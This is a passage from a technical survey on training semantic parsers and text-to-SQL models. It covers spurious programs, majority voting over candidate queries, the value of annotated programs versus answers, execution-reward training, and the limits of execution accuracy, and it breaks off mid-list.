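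Ouyang and Chen (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, generate the inputs automatically and group the programs by their behaviour, without calling a model again. This saves computing, but the choice then depends only on the programs themselves, so a mistake that most of them share looks like agreement. When two programs give different outputs for a new input, *BACE* (2026) keeps both outputs as possible tests, even though at least one must be wrong. It relies on later updates to the probabilities of programs and tests to remove the wrong tests.

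For database questions, *DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human annotator with a second program. One model call generates a small database on which the two leading queries return different results. Another writes a Python program to answer the question on that database, and the method picks the query whose result is closer to that program's. The hope is that a model that misreads a question when writing SQL will not make the same mistake when writing Python.

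They tested this on 500 questions from BIRD, a benchmark with large, realistic databases. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method found the right query in 21.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority query was right. It also overturned 3% of the majority's correct choices. Because the majority was right much more often than a minority query was, these errors lowered accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, offsetting more than half of the method's gains. Overall accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.6%. It rose by 2.2 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 2.4 points with XiYanCoder-7B, a model trained specially to write database queries.

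An invented database can also break the unwritten rules of the real one. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, avoid this by using a few rows from the real database. They trace which rows contributed to each query's result and look for a handful on which the results still differ. In one example, two queries count bank accounts in a region and differ only in that one has "East Bohemia" and the other "east Bohemia". One account and one district from the real data are enough to separate them, because the database spells the region with a small e.

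This search succeeded for 95% of query pairs. The weak point was the language model that answered the question from the rows. In one example with two clients and one credit card, it answered that both clients owned a card in 23% to 35% of attempts, depending on the format. The researchers therefore took the majority of three answers. Their method beat the alternatives when it had only two or three candidates and no count of how often the model had produced each.

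People make mistakes on such problems too, but the person who asked the question knows what they meant. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses the expected drop in uncertainty to choose a clarifying question for the user, rather than to choose a database. The system then removes the queries that conflict with the user's reply.

Both 2026 methods for database questions first run the candidate queries on the real database and keep one query from each group with the same result. If a spurious query returns the same result as the correct one, the two fall into the same group and either may be kept. The small databases then separate only queries whose results already differ on the real data, whereas Pasupat and Liang altered their tables to separate programs that gave the same result on the original ones.

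## What can the wording and the other examples reveal about the right program?

The question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" contains no word for race times, which is a reason to doubt the program that picks the winning row with the longest time. Many other training questions also contain "last", and in most of their tables the last row will not have the longest time. A parser can use both kinds of evidence without collecting more answers. Each method relies on an assumption about how sentences relate to programs, and can reinforce a spurious program when that assumption is wrong.

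### One pattern for many sentences

In the NLVR image dataset, "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" differ in only four details. Goldman and colleagues replaced such details with their types, which turns both sentences into the same *abstract example*, "There are [comparison] [number] [colour] [shape] touching the wall." They did the same to the matching parts of the programs. This took seven types and a handwritten list of 25 pairs of words and program terms, such as "yellow" and IsYellow. About 200 of these patterns covered half of the 3,163 training sentences.

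The researchers wrote programs for 106 sentence patterns, and a computer filled in different details to produce 6,158 sentences paired with programs. The parser learned first from these pairs and then from true-or-false answers. During the second stage, a *cache* stored the program patterns that the parser had tried for each sentence pattern, along with their average reward. For every new sentence with that pattern, the search added the ten best program patterns to its beam. A program that is right about yellow squares by accident will usually be wrong about blue circles, which lowers the average reward for its pattern.

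On the development set, the full parser was right about all four images for 67.4% of sentences. Without the cache, that fell to 56.1%, not much more than the 52.4% for a parser trained only on the generated programs. The true-or-false answers therefore helped little until the parser could pool them across sentences.

The method assumes a small world with few types and standard names for them. It also has trouble with complex sentences. For "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", the parser might check only for the blue items. About half of the errors the researchers examined involved sentences that described an object with several clauses or nested clauses. Another error was reading "there are 2" as "exactly 2" instead of "at least 2". Pooling doesn't protect against such a regular misreading, because the misreading can earn rewards in many sentences at once.

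### Shared phrases and shared program parts

Two sentences with different patterns can share a phrase, as do "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object". In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) gave an extra reward to programs that represented the shared phrase in the same way.

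To find the part of a program that belongs to a phrase, they used the parser's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each word influences each step of the program. A step belongs to the phrase if the phrase's words have at least 60% of the weight. The extra reward compares the steps from the two programs:

F1 = 2 × (steps in common) / (steps in first program + steps in second program)

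Suppose the related program uses *yellow*, *above* and *black* for the phrase. A candidate that uses all three scores 1, while one that checks only for something yellow scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. The related sentence has no known program either, so the parser averages this score over the related programs that gave the right answers, weighted by their probability. If the parser gives the phrase the same wrong meaning in both sentences and gets the right answers by accident, the extra reward reinforces the mistake.

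The reward also assumes that a phrase always calls for the same program part, which was not true in the formal language that Dasigi and colleagues had used. "There is a tower with exactly one block" called for a test on boxes, while "There is a tower with a black item on the top" called for a test on objects. Shortcuts that had kept programs short and the search easy caused this inconsistency, and Gupta and colleagues replaced them with more general functions.

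The new language alone raised the share of public test sentences handled correctly on all four images from 61.3% to 69.6%. The extra reward, applied to 1,579 pairs of sentences, then raised it to 71.0%. Most of the improvement came from people redesigning the language so that its programs were built more like the sentences.

### Rebuilding the sentence from the program

If a program means what the sentence means, it should be possible to work out the sentence from the program. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, trained a second network, an *inverse parser*, to do this. It calculates p(x | z), the probability of the sentence x given the program z. The parser, whose own distribution is q(z | x), then learns to raise

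Σ_z q(z | x) [log p(x | z) − log q(z | x)]

The first term in the bracket favours programs from which the inverse parser can rebuild the sentence. The second term keeps the parser from putting all its probability on one program too early. At first the parser learns only from answers. The inverse parser then starts to learn from the parser's candidate programs, but it doesn't affect the parser until the last phase.

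The questions were about Freebase, a large database of general facts. For a question about who endorses Coca-Cola, the original parser scored a program that looks up nutrients higher than one about product endorsements. The inverse parser lowered the first program's score and raised the second's.

On average, though, it changed little. On Spades, a set of 93,319 sentences, each with a name left out, the F1 score for answers rose from 32.4 to 33.1, and on GraphQuestions it rose from 17.30 to 17.33. The inverse parser has no correct programs to learn from, so a consistent mistake can pass its test. If the parser always used the nutrient relation for endorsements, the inverse parser could learn to turn "nutrient" back into "endorser". Cheng and Lapata acknowledge that nothing in the objective constrains the programs. When they trained both networks beforehand on a dictionary linking phrases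 to database relations, the Spades score reached 37.6.

### Tying each program part to its own words

Wang, Titov and Lapata (2019), in *Learning Semantic Parsers from Denotations with Latent Structured Alignments and Abstract Programs*, discuss the question of how many silver medals Turkey won. The answer is 0. The correct program selects Turkey's row and reads the silver column. A spurious one finds the row with the most silver medals, moves up one row and reads the silver column there. This program uses the silver column twice, although "silver" occurs only once in the question.

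Their parser first writes an outline, such as "select a column from some rows", and then fills in its blanks, called *slots*. Each slot must correspond to one continuous stretch of words, and no two stretches may overlap. The parser uses dynamic programming over all the permitted matchings to calculate the probability that each slot matches each word. It then fills each slot using an average of the possible words, weighted by these probabilities. This makes the spurious program above less likely but does not rule it out.

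An exhaustive search on WikiTableQuestions found about 200 consistent programs per question, but the programs for the whole dataset used only 23 outlines. The parser's test accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 41.4% when it used ordinary attention, which lets slots share words. On WikiSQL, its accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 75.3% with ordinary attention.

WikiSQL also has annotated queries, so Wang and colleagues could check whether the parser preferred correct programs over incorrect ones that also gave the right answer, which higher accuracy alone would not have shown. The average log-probability of the correct programs was −0.37 with the constraint and −0.85 without it, or typical probabilities of about 69% and 43%.

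Some questions require the parser to use one word twice. To answer "Which countries won as many silver medals as Turkey?", it needs the silver column once to find Turkey's total and again to compare the other countries with it. The constraint can also fail to rule out a spurious program. The program that uses race times could match its time column to an unused word such as "occur", and the parser would still have to learn that the two are unrelated.

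### Comparing candidates with one another

Pasupat and Liang ran candidate programs on altered tables and asked people for the right results. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) assumed that the most common result was right instead of asking people.

For each NLVR sentence, they ran the candidates on about 80 images from similarly worded training sentences. A candidate's score was the share of images on which it gave the most common result, and they removed candidates scoring below 0.8. For table questions, they used 40 other tables and adapted the programs to them, so a program about the most wins might become one about the most silver medals. Table results vary more than true-or-false results, so the score for tables depended on how many other candidates gave the same result.

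The filter works if spurious programs are wrong in different ways, but it makes the training data worse when most candidates share one error. Suppose seven of ten candidates share a misreading, three are correct, and the two readings give different results on 24 of 80 images. The most common result is then wrong on those 24 images. The seven wrong programs score 1, while the correct ones score 56/80, or 0.7, and the filter removes them.

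Lee and colleagues report a real case with the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". The program for "at least 2" scored 1, and the program for "exactly 2" scored 0.62. They counted "exactly 2" as correct, though Goldman and colleagues had counted it as the mistake. A program that only checks whether a box contains any object also scored 1. Every box in the dataset contains an object, so the most common result must have been "true" on all the images, and those images could not be used to rule out a program that is always true.

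In a hand check of 30 sentences, 99.5% of the programs the filter removed were spurious, but it removed only 40% of the spurious ones. Raising the threshold to 1 removed 82% of them but made the trained parser worse. The researchers suspect that a strict filter removes too many correct programs early in training. Their check used candidates from the end of training, when the parser is at its best and a majority is easiest to trust.

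Filtering raised the share of NLVR test sentences that the parser got right on all four images from 74.0% to 75.2%, and accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 44.4% to 44.8%. The NLVR gain came almost entirely from giving more weight to candidates that contained the terms expected from the sentence's words, since equal weights gave 74.1%. Weighting candidates by the parser's probabilities lowered the result to 72.5%, probably because this strengthened spurious programs that already had high probability.

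The same experiments also cast doubt on the reward for shared phrases. With the wider search that Lee and colleagues used, the parser scored 74.0% without that reward and 72.5% with it.

### Choosing a reward by what it teaches

It is hard to know in advance how much a matching column name or a short program should count. Agarwal and colleagues had the learner find out. Their *auxiliary reward* for a program z is

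R_φ(z) = R(z) × Σ_k φ_k f_k(z)

R(z) is the usual 1 or 0, so failed programs still get no reward. Each f_k is a feature of the program, such as its length or the share of its columns that the question mentions, and φ_k is that feature's weight. In the paper's main method, MeRL, the parser takes a training step with the current weights. The learner then measures the updated parser's success rate on held-out questions and adjusts the weights to raise it. This assumes that a parser trained on spurious programs will do worse on new questions.

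One question was which tree in India is the densest. An earlier parser ignored the words "in India" and returned the densest tree in the table, which happened to be Indian. The parser with the learned reward selected the Indian trees first.

Test accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.1% on WikiTableQuestions and from 74.2% to 74.8% on WikiSQL. MeRL beat the older method, MAPO, by 2.4 points on WikiSQL, but a broader search had already contributed 1.8 of those points.

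In an experiment with mazes, the researchers gave the learner the correct path for each training maze and added spurious paths, which reached the goal without following the instructions. The learner then reached the goal in 69.8% of new mazes with the ordinary reward and 74.5% with the learned one, compared with 92.6% when it trained on the correct paths alone. The learned reward made up only about a fifth of the drop caused by the spurious paths.

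A wrong program can get the right answer by the same coincidence on the held-out questions as on the training questions, because the reward for both depends only on the answer. For instance, the program that returns the first row of a medal table would keep succeeding on held-out tables ranked in the same way, so the method would not discourage it.

### What the methods have in common

The table compares each method with the closest version that lacks it. The figures are percentages, except for the F1 score on Spades. The NLVR scores are the share of sentences for which the answers are right on all four images.

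| Method | Assumption | Test | Without | With | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract examples (Goldman and colleagues) | Sentences with the same pattern need the same program pattern | NLVR, development | 7.1 | 67.4 | Nested descriptions |
| Consistency (Gupta and colleagues) | A phrase always needs the same program part | NLVR, public test | 69.6 | 71.0 | A formal language with shortcuts |
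| Generative ranker (Cheng and Lapata) | The right program lets one rebuild the sentence | Spades | 32.4 | 33.1 | A consistent mistranslation |
| Alignment (Wang and colleagues) | Each program part has its own words | WikiTableQuestions | 41.4 | 44.5 | One word with two jobs |
| Execution-based filtering (Lee and colleagues) | Spurious programs disagree with most others | NLVR, both tests | 74.0 | 75.2 | An error that most candidates share |
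| Learned reward (Agarwal and colleagues) | Spurious programs do worse on new questions | WikiTableQuestions | 43.3 | 44.1 | Coincidences that recur in new tables |

The gains are not directly comparable, since the later parsers started from a much higher level. Abstract examples produced by far the largest gain, but this method also used the most human help, including programs for 106 patterns. Several other methods needed human help too. The inverse parser needed a dictionary to make much difference, and the filter needed a list of expected terms. These methods save people from answering more questions, but someone who knows the formal language still has to supply some of the word meanings. The alignment method is the best counterexample, because it gained three points without a dictionary by using a general rule about words and program parts.

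### Voting by result

A large language model has already learned what most words mean, so developers can choose among its candidate queries without writing dictionaries. According to *DeepEye-SQL* (2025), the most common method is to run the queries on the database and return the most frequent result. This resembles execution-based filtering, but it picks an answer instead of cleaning training data, and it uses only the real database.

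Voting is most reliable when the attempts make independent errors. Suppose each of N attempts is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between them, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

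p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This shrinks towards zero as N grows if the attempts are independent, but if they are correlated it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The N attempts then count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. By the same formula, 32 attempts count as 3.1, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3.

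The correlation arises because some questions mislead the model almost every time. If it misreads a question in the same way in 80% of attempts, more attempts only make that misreading more likely to be the most common answer. *Model Capability Dominates* also tested different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found that they did not help.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, measured what voting misses on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, the benchmark with large databases. They took 32 queries per question from Qwen3-Coder, a general coding model, from their own specialist model, or half from each. A query counts as right here if it returns the same result as the annotators' query:

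| Source of queries | At least one right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Specialist | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Both | 82.7% | 74.1% |

Between 5% and 9% of the questions had a right query that the vote did not choose. Generating 16 queries instead of eight from the same model helped little, producing a right query for only 27 or 28 more questions. The specialist found a right query for fewer questions than Qwen3-Coder but did better in the vote, because more of its queries agreed with the right one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training with a reward for matching results. Concentrating its queries on fewer answers can therefore help a model in the vote, even though it finds a right query for fewer questions.

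Mixing the models beat voting with the specialist alone by one point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the gain may be small. It found that models make similar errors, especially when they share a developer or base architecture, or when they are individually accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme case. On its multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

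Recent database systems therefore do more than count how many queries give each result. *DexterSQL* (2026) accepts the most common result only if its share of the queries passes a threshold. *DeepEye-SQL* also uses this share to measure confidence, and when it is low, has a language model compare the leading queries in pairs. *XiYan-SQL* (2025) trains a model to choose between queries, using correct queries with small errors added as negative examples. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) runs a tournament between queries, judged by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

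Such judging helped modestly when Luo and colleagues tested it with a stronger mix of models. Three ways of counting votes gave 74.9% to 75.0%, judging alone gave 74.3%, and combining voting with judging gave 75.7%. The judge is also a language model, so it may accept the same misreading.

A system can also require more than a bare majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose voting thresholds for cases where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, or the reverse. A stricter threshold stops errors that only a narrow majority of the models make, but not those that nearly all of them make. In the fitted model, even a very large committee still makes some mistakes.

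## Are annotated programs worth their price?

Researchers began to train parsers on answers because annotated programs seemed too expensive. Clarke and colleagues made that argument in 2010, and a year later Liang and colleagues reported that their parser, trained on answers, matched or beat parsers trained on programs. Later experiments, which kept the model fixed or timed the annotators, suggest that annotated programs are better value than the early researchers assumed.

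### The case for answers

The 2011 parser was tested on GeoQuery, the set of 880 questions about US geography from which Clarke and colleagues took theirs. The parser's programs are trees of database terms. For "states that border Texas", the tree links *state* to *border* and *border* to *Texas*, so it resembles a grammatical diagram of the phrase. A short handwritten list contains the terms that certain words can stand for. In this list, "most" is matched to the operation that finds a maximum, but a common noun such as "city" can stand for a city, a state or a river, and the parser has to learn the right one from the answers.

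Every weight starts at zero. A beam search builds trees for longer and longer stretches of the question, keeping up to 100 for each stretch. The parser runs the complete trees, adjusts its weights by maximum marginal likelihood, and repeats the search with the new weights. In the first round, the search finds a tree with the right answer for only about 30% of the training questions, but training on those raises the share to about 97% a few rounds later. Clarke and colleagues' parser could learn from a success only if its single highest-scoring program was right, so it needed more help to get started.

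Both groups used 250 questions for training and 250 for testing:

| Parser | Trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Answers | 73.2% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Programs | 80.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Answers | 84.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, with one example word per database term | Answers | 87.6% |

When trained on the usual larger set of 600 questions, the two versions of the newer parser scored 87.9% and 91.4%. A parser that Kwiatkowski and colleagues had trained on programs the year before answered 88.9% of questions correctly.

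These figures show that answers were enough to train a very good parser for GeoQuery. They are weaker evidence about the value of programs, because the winning parser also differed in its formal language, features and search. In the one comparison in the table that changes only the training data, training on programs scored seven points higher. The newer parser also needed its handwritten word list, whereas several program-trained parsers learned their vocabulary from the annotations.

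A correct answer didn't guarantee a correct program. The parser learned that "sparse" refers to elevation, because Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest elevation.

Liang and colleagues dealt with this problem in a second set of questions, about job advertisements. Nearly half the questions had an empty answer in the original database, which made many different programs look right. The researchers replaced that database with a random one of 100 jobs, in which each job had each possible property (such as using Java, or being at IBM) with probability 0.8. Two unrelated conditions then agree about a given job with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and about all 100 jobs with probability 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. A program that gives the right answer is therefore almost certainly the right program. But nobody could have looked up the answers in an invented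 database, so they had to come from running the annotated programs. An annotated program can produce an answer for any database, while an answer from a person covers only one.

### One model trained both ways

In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) challenged both claims behind the argument for answers, that programs add little accuracy and that they cost more. They used WebQuestions, a set of 5,810 questions that crowd workers had answered by browsing the Freebase website. Five annotators who knew how Freebase was organised wrote programs for 4,737 of the questions. They rejected the rest, some because Freebase was not suited to answering them and some because their meaning was unclear, as with "where did romans go?"

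The researchers then trained the same parser in two ways on 3,098 questions and tested it on 1,639. The parser builds candidate queries by starting from a person, place or thing named in the question and following relations in the database. When it learns from answers, each candidate gets a training score that depends on how well its answers match the recorded ones:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the candidate's answers that are right, and R is the share of the right answers that it returns. A query that returns three of four right answers and no wrong ones has P = 1 and R = 0.75, so its score is 0.86. When the parser learns from programs, a candidate gets this score only if it is consistent with the annotated program, and otherwise gets zero.

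| Training data | Average F1 | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 66.8 | 58.8% |
| Programs | 71.7 | 63.9% |

Training on annotated programs raised both figures by about five points, even though the parsers were tested only on their answers. The researchers examined questions on which the two versions differed and found that the answer-trained parser could confuse closely related relations. For "what are the songs that justin bieber write?", a parser may look up the tracks he recorded instead of those he composed. The two lists probably overlap a good deal, so the wrong query can still earn a high F1 score when training uses only answers, but it scores zero when compared with an annotated program.

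Training on annotated programs also did better in the other comparisons that hold the model fixed, by about two points for Min and colleagues' parser on WikiSQL and by 27 points for Li and colleagues' arithmetic phrases.

Yih and colleagues suspect that annotated programs helped because Freebase is large. Many chains of relations can connect a person in the question to the right answer, and an annotation rules out nearly all of them. They expect programs to help less in a small database with few such chains.

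### Why a list of answers can take longer

To compare the effort involved, the researchers had one expert label 50 of the questions twice, once by finding the answers on the Freebase website and once by building a program in an interface made for the purpose.

| Labels | Average time per question | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original crowd answers | Unknown | 66% |
| Expert's answers | 82 seconds | 92% |
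| Expert's programs | 21 seconds | 94% |

At these speeds, labelling the 3,098 training questions would take about 18 hours with programs and 71 hours with answers.

The interface explains much of the difference, because the expert did not have to type any code. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", the interface offers the character Meg Griffin and the show Family Guy as starting points. The expert picks Meg Griffin, picks *actor* from a list of relations, and then adds one filter for the show and another for voice performances. The computer turns these choices into a query.

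The other reason is that the length of a program does not depend on the number of answers. A program that asks for everything a busy actor has appeared in needs only a starting point and a relation, but someone answering by hand has to find and copy out every title, and can easily miss one. Of the 50 questions, 14 had several answers, and the crowd workers got only six of these completely right. They got 27 of the other 36 right (75%), so long lists account for some of their errors but not all.

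This is a small test. The difference between 92% and 94% is a single question, and the same expert labelled every question twice, so memory may have helped with whichever label came second. The test also compares a specialised tool for programs with an ordinary website for answers, and a better tool for listing answers might have narrowed the gap. Most of the questions were simple, and the interface couldn't express about 3% of the set, so the researchers edited those queries by hand. The cost of the crowd workers' time is unknown, so the test doesn't show which kind of label is cheaper. It does show that the expert's time, which Clarke and colleagues had treated as the main obstacle, can be cut to seconds per question.

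Programs also last longer than answers. Yih and colleagues point out that the answer to "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" could change when someone updates the database, but the program would stay the same.

### Experts on Wikipedia tables

WikiTableQuestions, the dataset with the question about the last first-place finish, was a harder test because its questions often need several steps. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, had two experts write SQL queries for its training questions, at an average of 33.9 seconds per query. The experts covered 81% of the questions, or 11,468, which works out to about 108 hours of writing, plus the time they spent checking each other's work. The remaining questions had no single right answer, needed information buried in text, or asked for something that SQL could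 not easily express, such as the most consecutive wins.

The expert annotators could record distinctions that an answer alone does not specify. For example, if a table is already sorted by date, a query can find the next game after a given one by taking the next row. The annotators instead wrote a longer query that looks for the earliest date after the given game, because it would still work if the table were in a different order.

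Experts do not always agree on a program. In a pilot round, one expert accepted the other's query only 70.4% of the time, though this rose to 94.5% after discussion.

Shi and colleagues' parser scored 54.1% on the test questions, compared with 48.8% for the best earlier parser, which, like all the earlier ones, had learned from answers alone. Both parsers used BERT, an early pretrained language model, but their designs differed, so the annotated programs may not account for all of the five-point difference.

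The experts also marked which words of each question corresponded to which part of the query, and called the result SQUALL. In a question about who has "the highest rank", for example, "the highest" corresponds to the instructions that sort the rows and keep the first. Wang and colleagues' parser had to infer such matches. Marking them took another 15 seconds per question, so 100 questions with both kinds of annotation took as long to annotate as 144 with queries alone. Adding the word matches to the queries in training raised answer accuracy by 4.4 points.

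A few annotations gave most of that benefit. Marking the words in 5% of the queries raised accuracy by 2.5 points, much as annotating 20 help articles had closed most of the gap for Branavan and colleagues' Windows system. When the researchers gave a parser the correct matches at test time as well, the share of queries it got exactly right rose from 37.8% to 61.7%. Many of the parser's remaining errors evidently came from failing to link words to the right columns and operations.

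### Plain-English steps as a substitute

Someone who doesn't know SQL can still explain how to work out an answer. *Weakly Supervised Text-to-SQL Parsing through Question Decomposition* (Wolfson, Deutch and Berant, 2021) uses such explanations to build queries automatically. For "What is the ship name that caused most total injuries?", the explanation has five steps: take the ships, take the injuries, count the injuries for each ship, keep the ship with the highest count, and give its name.

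A computer matches the phrases in each step to columns of the database, works out how to connect the tables, and turns the step into SQL by a fixed rule. If the finished query doesn't return the known answer, the computer tries other columns and a few standard changes, such as adding up a column instead of counting its rows. It keeps the first query that returns the right answer.

This produced a query for 77.8% of 9,313 questions from five datasets. The researchers checked 100 of the queries by hand and judged that 95 matched the meaning of their questions. Most searches guided by answers alone do far worse, usually finding many spurious programs for each correct one. Here the steps fix the structure of the query before the search begins, so the answer is needed only to settle details such as which column "authors" refers to.

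The researchers then trained the same language model on these automatic queries and on the expert ones. On Spider, the dataset with many databases, the model scored 65.8% with the automatic queries and 68.0% with the full expert set. It scored 66.4% when they limited the expert set to the 5,349 questions that also had automatic queries, so most of the loss came from missing questions rather than faulty queries. On GeoQuery, the score fell further, from 82.1% with expert queries to 74.5% with automatic ones, and using equal numbers of questions removed only about a third of that loss.

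People don't have to supply all the steps. When a model given steps for only 700 Spider questions predicted them, the Spider score was 62.9%.

But the method still needs the answers. Mistakes in the experts' queries caused 6% of the 100 failures analyzed, which suggests that the answers came from running those queries. Wolfson and colleagues note that people can answer questions about small tables, but leave open how people would answer questions about a large database.

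### Fine-tuning or execution reward?

Since 2025, developers of models that write SQL have faced a newer version of this choice. They can use *fine-tuning*, which trains a pretrained model to reproduce the annotated query token by token, or an *execution reward*, where the model writes its own queries and learns from whether they return the right results.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SQL-R1*, and Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, both started from a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters. They also used OmniSQL, a version of that model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on 2.5 million synthetic examples. *ReToolSQL* (2026) made a similar comparison with a stronger starting point. The scores are the percentage of BIRD development questions for which the model's query gave the right result:

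| Source and fine-tuning data | Starting model | Fine-tuning only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 200,000 synthetic examples | 58.2 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2.5 million synthetic examples (OmniSQL) | 58.2 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, 2.5 million synthetic examples (OmniSQL) | 50.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| *ReToolSQL*, selected solutions by a teacher model and the model itself | 71.2 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

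Ma and colleagues let each model write eight queries and take a vote, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

Execution reward works well with few examples. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 questions, and Yao and colleagues used BIRD's training set, which has fewer than 10,000. Yao and colleagues' model did as well on BIRD as one fine-tuned on 2.5 million synthetic examples, though BIRD's training questions also resemble its test questions more closely than the synthetic examples do. On Spider, the fine-tuned model did better, 87.9% to 85.0%.

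Using both methods usually worked best. The exception was fine-tuning on 200,000 synthetic examples, which made the model slightly worse on BIRD. Adding the reward afterwards raised its score to just above the starting point, about four points below the model trained with the reward alone. *ReToolSQL* suggests how the two methods complement each other. Fine-tuning raised the share of questions the model could solve in at least one of 16 attempts from 76.9% to 81.3%, while the reward mainly made single attempts more reliable.

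A model can learn more from a query's result than from the whole query. One likely reason is that the same query can be written in several ways. For example, to find the largest value in a column, a programmer can select the maximum, or sort the column in descending order and keep the first row. Fine-tuning on one version makes the model less likely to produce the other, but both earn the same execution reward. Yao and colleagues add that fine-tuning on queries often fails to teach the reasoning that leads to them. The older parsers benefited less from these advantages because they started with far less knowledge than the Qwen model, which could answer half of BIRD's questions before this training started.

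### The query behind the reward

An execution reward still requires annotation, because something has to determine the right result. For the models in the table, that is the *gold query*, the query recorded as correct for the question. Yao and colleagues run it alongside the model's query and give a reward of 1 if the results match, 0.1 if the model's query runs but its result doesn't match, and 0 otherwise. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes this dependence on the gold query's result as a weakness of the basic reward, since a model that rarely matches it gets little to learn from. Some developers therefore add partial rewards, which can depend on the gold query even more directly. Reasoning-SQL, for example, also rewards overlap between the wording of the model's query and the gold query.

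Crowd workers supplied the results themselves for WikiTableQuestions, but BIRD's 95 databases hold 33.4 gigabytes of data, and nobody could answer most questions about them by reading. Someone has to write a query to get the result, so the developer pays for the program even if training uses only the result. Execution reward and fine-tuning are therefore two ways to use the same annotation, and the saving Clarke and colleagues hoped for has largely disappeared.

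Gold queries also need filtering before they can be used to compute a reward. Some in BIRD and Spider return nothing, so any query that also returns nothing would earn the full reward. Yao and colleagues removed these and any queries that took more than five seconds to run, which eliminated about 1,400 questions from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

Developers can avoid much of the expense by having language models write the training examples, but these examples need checking. When Yao and colleagues added a synthetic collection to the training data of a model with 14 billion parameters, its BIRD score fell from 64.9% to 64.6%. They then kept only the examples for which their best model matched the gold result at least once in ten attempts, and the score rose to 66.5%. This filter removes many faulty examples, but also correct ones that the model cannot yet solve.

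Several recent systems use far fewer examples and select them more strictly. *ACE-SQL* (2026) fine-tunes on 14,184 of the synthetic set's 2.5 million examples and discards any whose query doesn't reproduce the gold result. *LIMIT* (2026) also combines fine-tuning with an execution reward on a small, carefully chosen set.

The strongest recent evidence for paying experts comes from ReViSQL, a system described in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). SQL experts reviewed about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples in two to four rounds and corrected the questions, queries and accompanying notes. With the same reinforcement learning algorithm, training on the corrected examples instead of the original training set raised accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9 points. By comparison, adding an execution reward to a fine-tuned model raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.7 points in the experiments in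 the table.

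## How often does a matching result hide a wrong database query?

Benchmarks usually score a system that turns questions into SQL by its *execution accuracy*, the share of its queries that return the same result as the gold query on the test database. On BIRD, between 15% and 21% of the queries that pass this check return a different result from the gold query on some other database. In these cases, though, the gold query is often the one that is wrong. A small hand-checked sample suggests that about one in twenty of the queries that pass is wrong.

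Execution accuracy can mislead in three ways. In a *lucky match*, a wrong query returns the right result by accident. The check can also reject a correct query, for example because it returns a harmless extra column. And if the gold query is wrong, systems that repeat the annotators' mistake score higher than systems that avoid it.

### Over 34 or at least 34

Suppose a table lists three people, aged 25, 41 and 52, and the question is who is at least 34. The gold query selects the rows where the age is 34 or more. A query for ages over 34 returns the same two people, so it scores as correct. The mistake shows only on a database that contains somebody aged exactly 34. A query for ages over 33 is also worded differently from the gold query, but it's right whenever ages are whole numbers.

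Two queries q and g are *semantically equivalent* if ⟦q⟧_w = ⟦g⟧_w for every possible database w. One database on which the results differ is enough to disprove equivalence, but no number of matching results can prove it. Equivalence is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it for every pair of queries. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, note that formal provers work only for restricted kinds of query, and that the provers available at the time could not handle sorting or comparisons between decimal numbers.

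Benchmarks therefore use stricter or looser substitutes for equivalence:

exact match ⇒ equivalence ⇒ match on a test suite ⇒ match on one database

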